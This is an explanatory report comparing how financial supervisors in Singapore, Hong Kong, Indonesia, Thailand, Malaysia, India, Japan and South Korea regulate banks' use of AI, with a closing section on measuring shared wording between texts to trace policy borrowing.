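Under the draft, a firm should apply the whole four-part framework only if AI is an integrated part of a business process. Otherwise basic policies are enough, which limits the burden. A bank whose staff occasionally use a chatbot to polish an email would need only basic policies, while one that scores loan applicants by machine should clearly apply the whole framework. Many uses are harder to classify. If most analysts in a credit department now draft their reports with a chatbot, though no procedure requires it, a bank and its examiner could disagree about whether the chatbot has become part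 of the process.

#### What changed after consultation

The clearest change is the timetable. MAS had proposed a 12-month transition period, according to Linklaters. The final guidelines keep 12 months for oversight and risk systems but allow 24 months for controls and capability. A bank could therefore list its loan model in the inventory and rate it high-risk a year before MAS expects the matching controls to be complete. This order makes sense because a bank must rate a model's risk before it can scale its testing to that rating. However, evidence on how well the full set of controls works will not be available until late 2028.

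Firms had good reason to want more time. The law firm Linklaters, in *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions*, called the draft generally less prescriptive than the European Union's AI Act but expected it to require major compliance work. Linklaters sells advice on such work, so its estimate may be high. Still, listing every use of AI in a large bank and renegotiating contracts with suppliers are both big jobs.

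According to Tan, MAS said that respondents to the consultation had expressed "strong support" for a principles-based and risk-proportionate approach. One of them was the Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (ASIFMA), a trade body based in Hong Kong. In its letter to MAS, ASIFMA (2026) strongly supported the aim of promoting responsible AI while protecting consumers and markets. Financial firms nearly always prefer principles to detailed rules, so we can learn little from these responses about which controls they disputed.

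#### Agents

MAS's guidelines already cover AI agents, but MAS plans to consult the industry again in 2027 on what further guidance firms need for them. While MAS was still finishing the guidelines, Fintech News Singapore reported that they would cover agentic AI, and that MAS's chairman, Gan Kim Yong, favoured principles because firms could keep applying them as AI evolved. The planned consultation suggests that MAS doubts whether general principles are enough for agents.

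Customers have begun to use their own AI agents, which poses a difficulty. In November 2026 the head of MAS, Chia Der Jiun, warned the public not to give AI agents the login details of their financial accounts, because safeguards were still too weak. According to *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (Goh, 2026), MAS will develop a common "know your agent" protocol for exchanging trusted information between customers' agents and financial institutions. It would let a bank check an agent's identity and authority. The name echoes "know your customer", banks' long-standing duty to verify their customers' identities.

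The guidelines were written for AI that the bank chooses, lists in its inventory and tests. A bank cannot put a customer's agent in that inventory. If the agent logs in with the customer's password, the bank may not know that it is dealing with software, or whether the customer agreed to the payment the agent is about to make.

### Hong Kong's 12 principles of 2019

The HKMA's *High-level Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is a four-page letter to the chief executives of all banks. The HKMA had surveyed the banks in the third quarter of that year and found that many were using AI or planning to. They had started with chatbots and personalised marketing and were moving on to internal work such as fraud detection. The HKMA kept the principles general because it thought rigid requirements might hold the technology back. Banks may apply the principles in proportion to the risk.

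The letter's twelve principles follow the life of an AI system, with one on governance, seven on design and development, and four on monitoring and maintenance. The board and senior management remain accountable for every decision that AI makes for the bank. They should also define the roles of the "three lines of defence", which are the business units that take risks, the risk and compliance staff who check them, and the internal auditors who check both.

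At the design stage, the HKMA asks for developers with the right experience and for data that are accurate, complete, timely and consistent. Banks should validate a model rigorously before using it, preferably with help from someone independent of its developers. They should build in audit logs so they can later find out why something went wrong. Vendors have to pass checks based on the same principles. Before providing a service powered by AI, banks should tell consumers that it uses AI and what the risks are.

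Under the principle on explainability, AI applications should be explainable to all relevant parties, with "no black-box excuse", but the level of explanation only has to be appropriate to how much the application matters. Read strictly, the first part would rule out many neural networks, because even their developers cannot fully describe how they work. The second part allows a bank to use one if it can give good enough reasons for each result, perhaps with a second program that estimates which inputs mattered most. These estimates can be wrong, and the letter sets no standard for their accuracy.

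After launch, banks should keep checking models that learn from live data, since their behaviour can change. Where possible, they should use sanitised data instead of data that identify people. The HKMA also names data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from, and adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input to fool a finished model. For instance, someone could arrange small payments so that a failing shop looks healthy. Banks also need a way to suspend the AI promptly and return to human staff or conventional methods.

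### Hong Kong's later circulars and its sandbox

In its letter of 1 November, the HKMA announced separate guidance on consumer protection, which it issued four days later. That circular covers big data analytics as well as AI, under the headings of governance and accountability, fairness, transparency and disclosure, and data privacy. It is much closer to Singapore's FEAT principles than the earlier letter. Under the circular, customers should be able to ask about a decision and request a review, and banks should, where appropriate, explain on request what kinds of data and factors they used.

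In August 2024 the HKMA extended the same four headings to generative AI. Because such systems can produce fluent answers that are false, the HKMA said banks should keep a person involved in customer-facing applications in the early stages. Banks should also let customers opt out of generative AI where possible, or otherwise offer a review. The circular hardly affects a conventional credit score, but it would apply if the bank used a language model to write to refused applicants and the model invented a reason for the refusal.

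The SFC followed in November 2024 with a circular for securities firms that use generative AI language models. It sets out core principles on senior management's responsibility, model risk, cybersecurity and data, and third-party providers. The SFC treats investment recommendations, advice and research for clients as high-risk uses. It expects extra safeguards for these, including human review of the output before it reaches the client and tests of whether rewording a question changes the answer. Unlike Hong Kong, Singapore covers banks and securities firms in one set of guidelines, issued by MAS.

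Hong Kong has also relied on supervised trials. In August 2024 the HKMA and Cyberport, a government-owned technology campus, opened a sandbox in which banks could test generative AI under the HKMA's guidance. The city's financial authorities jointly expanded it in March 2026. A sandbox can give supervisors useful evidence, but the banks in it volunteer and bring projects they expect to succeed, so officials may see too few failures.

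The HKMA published its framework on accountability, resilience and trust eight days after Singapore's final guidelines came out, too soon for the final version to have inspired it. Singapore's draft could have inspired the framework, since it had been public for eleven months.

### One loan model under both sets of guidance

A bank that uses the same model to score small shops in both cities would face the following expectations. The Singapore column combines the FEAT principles with the 2025 draft, and the Hong Kong column combines the HKMA's two circulars of November 2019.

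| Task | Singapore | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| Document | List the model with a risk rating, and record its development well enough for a reviewer to follow and potentially repeat | Build in audit logs and keep them, with design documents, for an appropriate time |
| Test | Test in proportion to the rating, and regularly review data, model and decisions | Validate before launch, preferably with an independent party, and review periodically |
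| Explain | Disclose the use of AI in general communications; on request, explain the data used, their effect and the consequences | Disclose the use of AI and its risks before the service; on request and where appropriate, explain the data and factors used |
| Offer the customer | A way to ask, appeal and obtain a review that considers verified new information | A way to ask and obtain a review |

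The two cities' guidance differs most on record-keeping. Hong Kong's audit logs would let an investigator trace what happened to one shopkeeper's application, while Singapore's development records would let a reviewer work out why the model treats shopkeepers in general as it does. A careful bank would keep both kinds of record in either city, but an examiner who followed the text closely would ask for different files in each.

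Suppose a bank refuses a shopkeeper a loan after its model lowered the shop's score because card payments halved in March. In a review, the shopkeeper can show that the street was closed for roadworks and that trade has since recovered. Under Singapore's FEAT principles, the bank should take this evidence into account once it has verified it. A Hong Kong bank would probably do the same in a fair review.

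Singapore and Hong Kong word their guidance on fairness differently. Suppose a bank's lending model approves 70% of applicants who have at least a year of payment records and 20% of those with less. If 80% of male applicants but only 60% of female applicants have at least a year of records, the bank will approve 60% of the men and 50% of the women, even though the model doesn't use sex as an input. Singapore's FEAT principles allow the bank to keep the model if it can justify the gap, for example by showing that applicants with shorter records default more often. The HKMA wrote that AI-driven decisions should not "discriminate or unintentionally show bias against any group of consumers", and made no exception for gaps that a bank can justify.

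Hong Kong is therefore stricter on paper. Whether it is stricter in practice depends on whether an examiner there regards a gap with a sound statistical reason as bias, which neither authority's principles settle. Many would not, since the alternative is to make the bank lend to people it expects to default. Others would ask whether the bank could find a better measure than length of records, one that did not count against women who had only recently opened their shops.

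### What the authorities cite

The HKMA acknowledged foreign influence in 2019, writing that it had developed its principles with regard to sound industry practices and "similar principles formulated by leading overseas authorities". It did not name these authorities. MAS was an obvious candidate, having published its principles a year earlier in a rival financial centre where many of the same banks operate. But the Dutch central bank had also published AI principles for finance in July 2019, and the HKMA could have used either or both.

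The contents of the Hong Kong letter do not show whether it drew on Singapore's FEAT principles or the Dutch ones. The letter covers accountability, ethics, fairness and transparency, which are the four FEAT headings, but the Dutch principles include all four as well. The Dutch principles also have a heading for skills, which matches the HKMA's principle on expertise and has no equivalent in FEAT. This is weak evidence of Dutch influence, because bank supervisors ask for competent staff in almost all their guidance.

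In the letter, the HKMA said it acted because the survey had shown AI spreading among its own banks. If so, a domestic problem prompted the guidance and foreign texts helped the HKMA decide what to write, which is policy transfer without clear evidence of diffusion. However, the survey may have been only part of the reason, since the HKMA would be unlikely to mention a rival's example in a letter to banks.

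MAS was vaguer still in October 2026. Tan reports that, in its statement on the final guidelines, MAS noted that financial regulators and international bodies were "highlighting the need to manage AI risks effectively" while letting firms benefit from the technology. MAS thus aligned Singapore with these bodies but did not credit anyone with a particular idea.

Influence may also have run from Hong Kong to Singapore. The HKMA's 2019 letter already covered staff expertise, audit trails, cyberattacks and checks after launch. Of these, only the last has its own principle in FEAT, on regular review, but all four appear in Singapore's draft guidelines six years later. More probably, though, both authorities drew on older practice in model risk management, outsourcing and computer security. MAS had also spent 2024 examining its own banks, which gave it more direct material than a four-page letter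 from Hong Kong. The inventory and the three-factor rating, the most distinctive parts of the Singapore draft, are not in the letter. A later Hong Kong document that used the same three factors would therefore be much better evidence of borrowing than another list of shared principles.

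## Guidance in six other Asian jurisdictions

Supervisors in Indonesia, India, Malaysia and Thailand published their main texts on AI between April and September 2025. MAS's draft guidelines came out on 13 November, so none of the four could have borrowed from them, but the FEAT principles and MAS's December 2024 information paper were already available. Japan and South Korea revised their texts in 2026, after the Singapore draft was published. Japan's supervisor mentioned the draft but set no expectations of its own. South Korea's supervisor had presented its seven principles in December 2024, almost a year before the draft.

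The six jurisdictions also issued different kinds of documents. Indonesia and Thailand issued guidelines, South Korea issued guidelines that it calls self-regulatory, Japan and Malaysia published discussion papers, and India's central bank published an expert committee's report.

### Indonesia

OJK, Indonesia's financial supervisor, started its AI guidance with financial technology (fintech) firms. In 2023, it worked with four trade associations to issue a code of ethics for these firms' use of AI. The associations represent fintech firms in general, sharia-compliant fintech, online lending and crowdfunding, as Crowdfund Insider's *Indonesia* (2023) reported. OJK later listed itself and the associations as the code's joint authors.

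On 29 April 2025, OJK and the leaders of the commercial banks' associations launched *Artificial Intelligence Governance for Indonesian Banking*, a set of guidelines meant to speed up digital transformation through responsible use of AI (OJK 2025). In the foreword, Dian Ediana Rae, who heads banking supervision at OJK, writes that he hopes the document can serve as a "minimum reference" for banks. This is strong language for a guideline, because it implies that banks may do more than the document sets out but not less. However, the guidelines only complement OJK's rules on information technology and cyber resilience and, unlike those rules, have no regulation or circular number.

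MLex's *Indonesia's financial regulator issues AI governance guide for banks* (2025) summarises the guide as covering ethical standards, risk management, human oversight and legal compliance across the life of an AI system. That summary would also fit Singapore's guidelines. The guide's chapter on supervision and audit is more unusual. It covers several auditing methods in more than 30 pages, including the VCIO model, which breaks a value down into criteria, indicators and observable facts. FEAT gives examiners no comparable method. For example, an auditor checking a loan model for transparency might use the criterion that refused applicants understand the decision. One indicator could be whether the bank gives reasons, and the observable fact would be the letters it sends. The auditor grades these findings and combines the grades into a rating.

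OJK is unusually open about its foreign sources. A chapter of more than 60 pages compares regulation abroad and gives FEAT as an example of guidance for the financial sector. The reference list has eight items from Singapore. Only one, the FEAT principles, comes from MAS, and OJK dates it to 2024 instead of 2018. Most of the other seven come from the Singaporean agencies that regulate personal data and digital media, so comparing OJK's text only with MAS's documents would miss most of the Singaporean material that OJK consulted. From Hong Kong, OJK lists a 2022 HKMA guide on technology for compliance, but not the HKMA's 2019 AI principles.

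OJK also cites the European Union's AI Act, the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the OECD principles, and Indian and Japanese government papers. One diagram sets out steps for "providers" of "high-risk" AI systems, both terms from the EU act. OJK nevertheless writes that no regulation, standard or guide can yet be called best practice, because AI systems are still developing. This looks more like selective borrowing from many places than emulation of one leader. The references and borrowed terms are good evidence of policy transfer, but they do not show that a foreign example led OJK to act.

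One link in the list of references, to an article on AI strategy in banking, ends in a tag that ChatGPT adds to links, so someone on the team probably found the article through the chatbot. That proves little about the guidelines, but it suggests a way for principles to spread that did not exist when older studies of diffusion were written. If drafters in several capitals ask the same chatbot what AI guidance should contain, they may get similar answers without reading one another's work.

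OJK had domestic reasons too. Rae told ANTARA, the national news agency, that AI had considerable potential for misuse that could harm bank customers, and named biased algorithms and deepfakes among the risks. According to Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026), the guidelines remain the baseline for banks and may become a reference point for fintech firms. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Governance for Indonesian Banking* (2026) records that Indonesia's national contact point added them to the OECD's public register of AI policies in April 2026. Indonesia's hope of joining the OECD may explain the entry, but the entry came a year after the guidelines were launched.

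### Thailand

The Bank of Thailand consulted on its draft AI risk management guidelines for less than three weeks in June 2025. It issued the final version on 12 September, more than a year before Singapore finished its own guidelines. According to Mondaq's *Thailand Issues AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Service Providers*, the guidelines cover banks, specialised financial institutions and payment providers, and apply to AI that firms buy as well as AI they build. They address both governance and the development and security of AI systems.

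The US-ASEAN Business Council's *Thailand Issues New AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2025) lists Thailand's governance principles as fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, the four FEAT headings in MAS's order. The Dutch central bank's principles include these four among others. The council represents American companies in Southeast Asia and may have put the Thai principles into terms its members knew from Singapore. Even so, the match is a stronger sign of Singaporean influence than the loose overlap between FEAT and Hong Kong's 2019 letter.

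The Bank of Thailand meant its draft guidelines to align with "internationally accepted principles", according to Digital Policy Alert's *Thailand*, and with global best practices, according to MLex's *Thailand seeks public consultation on AI risk guidelines for financial sector* (2025). Neither source identifies whose principles or practices these were. The bank had already consulted on AI in Thai banking in 2021, so foreign models probably influenced the contents of the guidelines more than the decision to write them.

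The US-ASEAN Business Council calls the final Thai document voluntary, while MLex described the draft as proposed "rules". Nothing in these accounts is clearly missing from Singapore's and Hong Kong's texts, so Thailand is the closest match among the six. The Thai text was public two months before MAS's draft, so any influence could have run in either direction.

### Malaysia

Bank Negara Malaysia, the central bank, published a discussion paper on artificial intelligence on 5 August 2025. Two law firms read it slightly differently. HHQ's *Bank Negara Malaysia's Discussion Paper* calls it non-binding but notes that it sets out regulatory expectations as well as questions. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Bank Negara Malaysia Issues Discussion Paper on Artificial Intelligence* describes it as exploring how the current framework may need to evolve. A cautious bank might start to comply with the expectations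 in the paper before Bank Negara has decided what to require.

Bank Negara's survey found that 71% of banks and development finance institutions had at least one AI application in 2024, up from 56% a year earlier, according to The Sun's *Financial service providers increasingly adopting AI*. The HKMA had also given the spread of AI as a reason for its principles in 2019. Bank Negara's governor, Abdul Rasheed Ghaffour, said its paper also named priority areas for industry-led collaboration, according to Bernama's *BNM Advances Key Initiatives To Boost Digitalisation* (2025). By contrast, the guidance in Singapore and Hong Kong mostly concerns what each firm should do on its own.

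Both foreign and local firms responded to the consultation. ASIFMA (2025), the Hong Kong trade body that also responded to MAS, sent comments on 17 October. Bank Negara was still drawing on the industry's responses in a September 2026 speech, published by BIS as *Advancing banking governance and financial innovation* (2026). It said that firms had so far used AI mainly for their own benefit and should now use it together against scams, fraud and cyber threats, which no institution can solve alone.

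Bank Negara may be moving more slowly to learn from other regulators, since Malaysian officials can now study Singapore's final text and Thailand's first year of experience. It may also have had more urgent work to do. Distinguishing between these explanations would require evidence of what officials were waiting for.

### India

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) gave the task to a committee chaired by Pushpak Bhattacharya, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. RBI announced the plan on 6 December 2024 alongside its monetary policy statement and set up the committee on 26 December, according to an RBI press release. RBI's *FREE-AI Committee Report* (2025) came out on 13 August 2025. FREE-AI stands for "Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence".

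The FREE-AI Committee's report is a set of 26 recommendations to the RBI, although KPMG's *RBI FREE-AI Committee Report on Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement* (2025) calls it a framework that the RBI has released. The RBI would have to turn the recommendations into rules or guidelines before an examiner could hold a bank to them. They also do not commit SEBI, the separate securities regulator.

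The committee based its recommendations on seven principles, which it calls "sutras". TaxGuru names four of them as trust, people first, innovation over restraint, and fairness, and KPMG also mentions accountability and sustainability. The recommendations fall under six pillars: infrastructure, policy, capacity, governance, protection and assurance. Many of the recommendations, such as a board-approved AI policy, audits and incident reporting, would be familiar to a bank in Singapore.

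Under the infrastructure pillar, the Indian committee recommended shared data infrastructure and "indigenous" AI models for finance, meaning models developed in India. Singapore's and Hong Kong's guidance covers how firms should control the technology already available, whereas the committee also wanted to change what was available.

Foreign influence is harder to trace in India than in Indonesia. The committee spoke with international experts as well as Indian bankers, academics and regulators, according to GRC Report's *India's Central Bank Unveils Framework for Responsible AI in Finance*. Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan's *RBI Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence* discusses how the framework aligns with approaches abroad, but similarities alone don't show that the committee borrowed from them.

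### Japan

The Financial Services Agency (FSA) published version 1.0 of its AI discussion paper in March 2025 and version 1.1 on 3 March 2026. The paper reports how firms use AI, gives examples of how they manage the risks and explains how some existing laws apply. The FSA writes in both versions that the paper does not set out what its examiners look for or specific actions it expects of firms, so by that description it is not supervisory guidance.

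When Japan's FSA surveyed 130 firms in late 2024, many wanted it to clarify how existing rules applied to AI, starting with the rules on personal information. According to the FSA's *Publication of AI Discussion Paper (Version 1.1)* (2026), it then held a forum with firms, AI developers and academics from June to December 2025. In 2024 the FSA had found almost no generative AI in services used directly by customers, but by the time of the forum some firms were offering such services within narrow limits.

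Version 1.1 of the Japanese FSA's AI discussion paper adds examples of how to reduce risks to customers. FSA's *Overview of Revisions to AI Discussion Paper (Version 1.1)* (2026) sorts them into design and testing, guidance and warnings for customers, monitoring, and governance. The examples include pausing a transaction at set points until the customer has shown that they understand it, and keeping logs of conversations so that staff can find bad answers and contact the customers affected. Singapore's and Hong Kong's texts do not mention such pauses, and Japan only suggests them.

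FSA's *AI ディスカッションペーパー（第 1.1 版）* (2026) covers the case of a securities firm that wants to feed recorded customer conversations into a generative model that helps its sales staff, and to have a subsidiary build the system. Japanese rules restrict the exchange of non-public information between such companies, but the agency points to an existing exception for maintaining and managing computer systems, which it has long read as including their development. The firm does not necessarily have to remove non-public information first, as long as it has proper measures to keep the information from leaking out of the department that runs the systems.

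The FSA was less definite about AI that recommends investments directly to customers. Conduct rules apply if such a recommendation counts as "solicitation", which the FSA wrote depends on the facts of each case. It added that firms should first specify how they plan to use AI. Clarifying old law therefore gives less certainty to firms with newer ideas.

The FSA followed other supervisors closely. Its *AI Discussion Paper (Version 1.0)* (2025) reported that MAS was considering guidance for all financial firms, and a year later the FSA updated the passage to include MAS's draft of November 2025. The FSA also covered the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors the global financial system, IOSCO, the European Union, Britain, the United States and Hong Kong. It designed the forum to include foreign authorities, according to its *事務局説明資料* (2025). Yet it set no expectations of its own. A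 supervisor can evidently know a foreign text well and choose not to follow it, so citations are better evidence of knowledge than of influence.

Japanese banks have more detailed standards from the Center for Financial Industry Information Systems, which added items on AI to its computer security standards in March 2025. If the FSA finds a serious gap in the rules, it will first consider revising its principles and guidelines, but it has not ruled out changes to the law.

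### South Korea

South Korea's Financial Services Commission (FSC) first issued AI guidelines in July 2021. They called for three internal controls: ethical principles for AI, an organisation to oversee it and a risk management policy (Kim, *Financial Services Commission Unveils 'AI Guidelines in Finance'*). A guide to developing and using AI followed in August 2022 and a security guideline in April 2023. The latest revision of the guidance took effect on 22 June 2026.

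Bloomingbit's *Environmental Shifts for AI in Finance* explains that the older guidelines told firms what to do at each stage, from governance and design to operation and monitoring, while the new draft was organised around seven principles. Singapore moved in the opposite direction, from principles in 2018 to controls over the AI life cycle in 2025, so any resemblance between the two texts at some point was not due to both supervisors moving towards a common format.

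The FSC (2026) lists the seven principles as governance, legitimacy, AI as a means of assistance, credibility, financial stability, good faith and security. Fairness and transparency, two of the FEAT headings, are not on the list, but a firm could hardly put consumers' interests first, as the good-faith principle requires, without some attention to both. Under the financial stability principle, firms should keep risks to stability as low as possible at every stage, including when they design and train a system.

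South Korea's AI guidelines for the financial sector cover all financial companies, including fintech businesses. MLex's *South Korea revises finance-sector AI guidelines to reflect new risks* (2026) reports that they also cover other businesses whose AI may affect financial transactions. Firms can decide how to apply the guidelines based on their resources and the risk.

The FSC left the detail to other bodies. The Financial Supervisory Service, which examines firms, provides a risk management framework, and the Financial Security Institute provides a security guidebook. The institute has also developed a system for evaluating risks such as hallucinations, malfunctions and security incidents, and plans to use it formally from 2027, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Financial Security Institute Develops Financial AI Safety Evaluation System* (2026).

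The FSC gave mostly domestic and technological reasons for the revision. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Vice Chair Kim So-Young Chairs 'Financial Sector AI Council' Meeting*, it cited generative AI and stronger internal controls in the financial sector. It also wanted to account for rules under the country's AI Basic Act, a framework law passed in 2024. These reasons point more to a common cause and older national rules than to borrowing from abroad. But Kwon Dae-young, the FSC's vice chairman, said in June 2026 that authorities should also consider consistency with regulation elsewhere, so that firms could compete fairly abroad.

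### The eight jurisdictions compared

The rows for Singapore and Hong Kong are there for reference. For Japan, Malaysia and India, the fifth column gives a proposal or suggestion, because their documents do not set requirements for firms.

| Jurisdiction | Legal form and latest status | Scope | Principles | Not in Singapore's or Hong Kong's texts | Foreign documents cited | Domestic reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
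| Singapore | Voluntary principles, 2018; guidelines, October 2026 | All financial institutions | Fairness, ethics, accountability, transparency | (reference) | None named | MAS's review of banks' practices in 2024 |
| Hong Kong | Circulars from 2019; HKMA framework, October 2026 | Banks; separate SFC circular for securities firms | Governance, design, monitoring; consumer protection | (reference) | "Leading overseas authorities", unnamed | Spread of AI among banks |
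| Indonesia | Fintech code, 2023; bank guidelines, 2025, still the baseline in 2026 | Members of fintech associations; banks | Responsible and trustworthy AI | Method for auditors to rate values such as transparency | FEAT and other Singaporean texts, EU AI Act, NIST, OECD and others | Digital transformation; bias and deepfakes |
| Malaysia | Non-binding discussion paper, 2025; Bank Negara was discussing responses in September 2026 | Financial sector | Responsible adoption | Priority areas for joint industry projects | None identified | Rapid adoption by banks and insurers |
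| Thailand | Guidelines, September 2025, described as voluntary | Banks, specialised institutions, payment providers | Fairness, ethics, accountability, transparency | None apparent | "Internationally accepted principles", unnamed | Risks from data, models and cyberattacks |
| India | Committee report to the RBI, August 2025 | Financial sector, but does not commit SEBI | Seven "sutras", including trust, fairness and innovation over restraint | AI models for finance developed in India | None identified; committee spoke with international experts | Inclusion and efficiency |
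| Japan | Discussion paper, version 1.1, March 2026 | Financial firms of all kinds | None set | Pause until a customer shows understanding | FSB, IOSCO, EU, UK, US, Singapore, Hong Kong | Firms' hesitation and unclear rules |
| South Korea | Self-regulatory guidelines, June 2026 | All financial companies and some other businesses | Seven, from governance to security | AI only as an aid to people | None named | Generative AI, internal controls and the AI Basic Act |

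### Industry codes, guidelines and the law behind them

Indonesia's supervisor helped to write the country's fintech code, and South Korea's issued its guidelines, although both documents sound like self-regulation. The consequences of ignoring them matter more to a firm. In Singapore, poor observance of a guideline can affect MAS's view of the firm's risk. The Asia Business Daily's *Capital Research Institute* reports a complaint from a Korean researcher, Noh, that most guidelines on financial AI leave violations or sanctions unclear. Noh also found too little on withdrawing a faulty service or compensating the people it harmed. Guidelines that firms apply at their own discretion are unlikely to fill these gaps. The FSC may go further, as Libatique's *FSC sets human accountability standards for financial sector AI* reports that binding rules are under consideration.

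South Korean firms must also follow the AI Basic Act when they use AI that the Act defines as "high-impact". A bank whose loan model falls into that category has statutory duties specific to AI that a bank in Singapore does not have. South Korean law as a whole could therefore be stricter than Singapore's on the same model, even though South Korea's financial guidelines are softer.

Mainland China relies more on binding rules for particular technologies. OJK classes China's regulations on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI as hard law, though they are not specific to finance. Taiwan's supervisor issued guidelines and also directed industry associations to write their own rules.

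### The risk of not using AI

Japan's discussion paper is unusual in treating failure to use AI as a risk. The FSA warns of the "risk of not taking actions" (the Japanese phrase is closer to "the risk of not trying"), meaning that a firm may fall behind in technology and struggle to offer good services in the medium to long term. The FSA recalls that when the internet became commercial about 30 years ago, hardly anyone considered using it for financial transactions. It also tells firms that they need not solve every problem in the paper before they adopt AI.

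Regulators in Singapore and Hong Kong also want to encourage innovation, and the HKMA kept its principles general for that reason. Japan's FSA instead asks each firm's managers to weigh the harm of not adopting AI against the risks of using it.

The FSA's concern has local causes. The agency cites a government report that found people in Japan much less likely than those elsewhere to believe that current law makes AI safe to use. Firms also told the FSA that risks and regulation made them hesitate. The agency hopes that generative AI will help small institutions cope with labour shortages, and it plans to use money from a supplementary budget to help regional banks try it. In the trials, AI would answer customers' enquiries or help staff review a business's accounts, and the FSA would share the lessons with other regional banks.

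A supervisor that has urged banks to use AI, and paid for some of their trials, may find it harder to criticise a bank whose system fails. The FSA has promised to approach problems through dialogue and avoid discouraging firms too much, but it also says that firms must identify and control the risks. The first serious failure should make it clearer how the FSA will balance these two aims.

India has a related aim, which GRC Report describes as the RBI's vision of AI that expands inclusion and efficiency without compromising trust, ethics or stability. Inclusion means bringing people and small firms into the financial system, for example those with no credit history. TaxGuru and KPMG do not name it among the principles, so it appears to be a purpose of the framework more than a separate duty for banks. Shared data infrastructure could serve that purpose, because a small rural lender would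 struggle to collect enough training data by itself.

An invented example shows how such an aim could change a supervisor's judgement. Of 1,000 shopkeepers without a credit history, a bank that doesn't use AI refuses all. A second bank uses a scoring model and lends to 400 of them, of whom 40 default. A supervisor that looks only for harm from AI will count 40 defaults at the second bank and none at the first. One that also values inclusion will count the 360 people who repaid loans the first bank would have refused. It must still decide how many defaults are too many, because "innovation over restraint" sets no limit.

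### Whether AI may decide alone

South Korea's guidelines are the most restrictive of the eight on AI's role in decisions. Under them, AI should only assist people at the current stage, a person should supervise it, and final responsibility for a decision lies with the "AI supervisor", apparently the person who oversees the system. In 2024, Hong Kong asked banks to keep a person involved in the early stages of using generative AI for customers, but it did not extend this to all uses of AI.

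In Singapore, a bank that decides nine in ten loan applications by a model's score alone has to rate its reliance on the model as high and test the model accordingly. A South Korean bank that strictly followed the assistance principle would have an officer confirm every decision. This might catch some mistakes, but it could also shift blame from the managers who chose the model to an officer with no time to question it.

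The words "at current stage" suggest that the FSC expects to relax the principle. Kwon said that AI agents would play a larger part in recommending financial products, signing customers up for them and making payments. The FSC plans to consider rules on what agents may do and who is responsible for them, and then to test agents in its regulatory sandbox. An agent that completes a payment without human approval is more than an aid, so the FSC will have to change the principle before it can allow such agents outside the sandbox.

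## What shared wording can and cannot prove

Thailand's AI guidelines list the same four principles as Singapore's, in the same order. Anyone who concludes from this that Thailand borrowed from Singapore relies on four premises:

1. The two texts share words or some other feature, such as the order of a list.
2. Two authors working separately would be unlikely to produce that feature.
3. The later author had access to the earlier text.
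4. The two authors did not both take the feature from a common source.

Teachers who suspect cheating in an exam reason the same way. Two students who give the same right answer have probably learned the material, while the same strange mistake suggests copying. But the students may have sat in different rooms, or learned the mistake from the same textbook.

Even a successful argument is evidence of policy transfer more than of diffusion.

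### How to measure text reuse

The usual method cuts each text into short overlapping sequences of words. For example, "Banks should test models" contains two three-word sequences, "banks should test" and "should test models". The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of distinct sequences across both texts. Suppose one text has 12 distinct sequences, another has 15, and they share 6. Together they have 12 + 15 − 6 = 21, so their similarity is 6/21, or about 0.29. Identical texts score 1, and texts with no sequence in common score 0.

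The score is the same whichever text came first, so only dates or other evidence can show who copied whom. It is also too low to reveal short borrowings in long documents. If two guidelines of 10,000 sequences each share 100, their similarity is about 0.005, even if a drafter copied those 100 from a single paragraph. A researcher can instead measure what share of the shorter text's sequences appear in the longer one, which is 6/12, or half, in the first example.

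MAS and the HKMA both wrote clauses on accountability, which make a good real-world test. FIGI's *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy* reproduces the MAS clause, from FEAT, as "Firms using AIDA are accountable for both internally developed and externally sourced AIDA models". (AIDA stands for artificial intelligence and data analytics.) The HKMA wrote in 2019 that "the board and senior management of banks" should understand that they "remain accountable for all AI-driven decisions".

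These sentences have 12 and 15 three-word sequences, like the texts in the example, but they share none, so their similarity is 0/27, or zero. The nearest match is between "are accountable for" and "remain accountable for". With two-word sequences, they share only "accountable for", and the score is 1/28, or 0.04.

Hong Kong therefore did not copy this sentence from Singapore. It may still have borrowed the idea, since the HKMA acknowledged drawing on overseas principles and could easily have read FEAT. Cleary Gottlieb's *Meet FEAT* (2018) said FEAT was believed to be the first guidance of its kind from a central bank or financial regulator. A low score is weak evidence against borrowing when the later author has rewritten everything in its own style.

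High similarity scores can also mislead if a researcher picks a pair of sentences after looking through both documents for matches. Two 100-sentence documents give 10,000 possible sentence pairs, and a few will probably match by chance.

### Copying in laws and treaties

Political scientists have found a great deal of copying in laws and treaties. In *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014) studied the US health care law of 2010. The bill started as seven pages on mortgage subsidies for service personnel and ended as a law of more than 900 pages, as they explain in *Cracking the black box of lawmaking* (2015). To find out where the rest came from, they compared sections of the law with other bills in the same Congress. Their method, which biologists first developed for genetic sequences, finds the best-matching passages even if a few words have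 been added or removed. They found that the few bills that become law often contain language from bills that do not.

*Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (Hansen, Jansa and Gray, 2018) compared the texts of 12 policies that spread across the 50 US states between 1982 and 2014. It used cosine similarity, which compares how often each word occurs in two texts and ignores word order. Less professional legislatures copied more from earlier adopters, and the paper gives a lack of money for staff as the most likely reason.

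Treaties contain even more copying. Allee and Elsig's *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied-and-Pasted?* (2015) examines preferential trade agreements, in which countries give each other better terms than they give others. The 2019 version reports at least 100 agreements that each took 80% or more of their contents from a single earlier treaty, and many that took 95% or more, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied and Pasted?* (2019). Copying was most common among governments with little capacity and among powerful states that wanted to spread their own rules.

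These scores seem to reflect real similarities in policy. *Text as Policy* tested a similar method on US state bills and found that bills shared a lot of text when a national body of legislatures had classed them as covering the same policy.

If financial supervisors behave like legislatures and treaty negotiators, those with few staff should copy the most. But the American studies compared laws written in one language and a shared legal style. Supervisors in Asia write in many languages, and their AI principles often fill only a few pages. Low similarity scores between these documents are therefore less surprising and less informative than low scores between two trade agreements.

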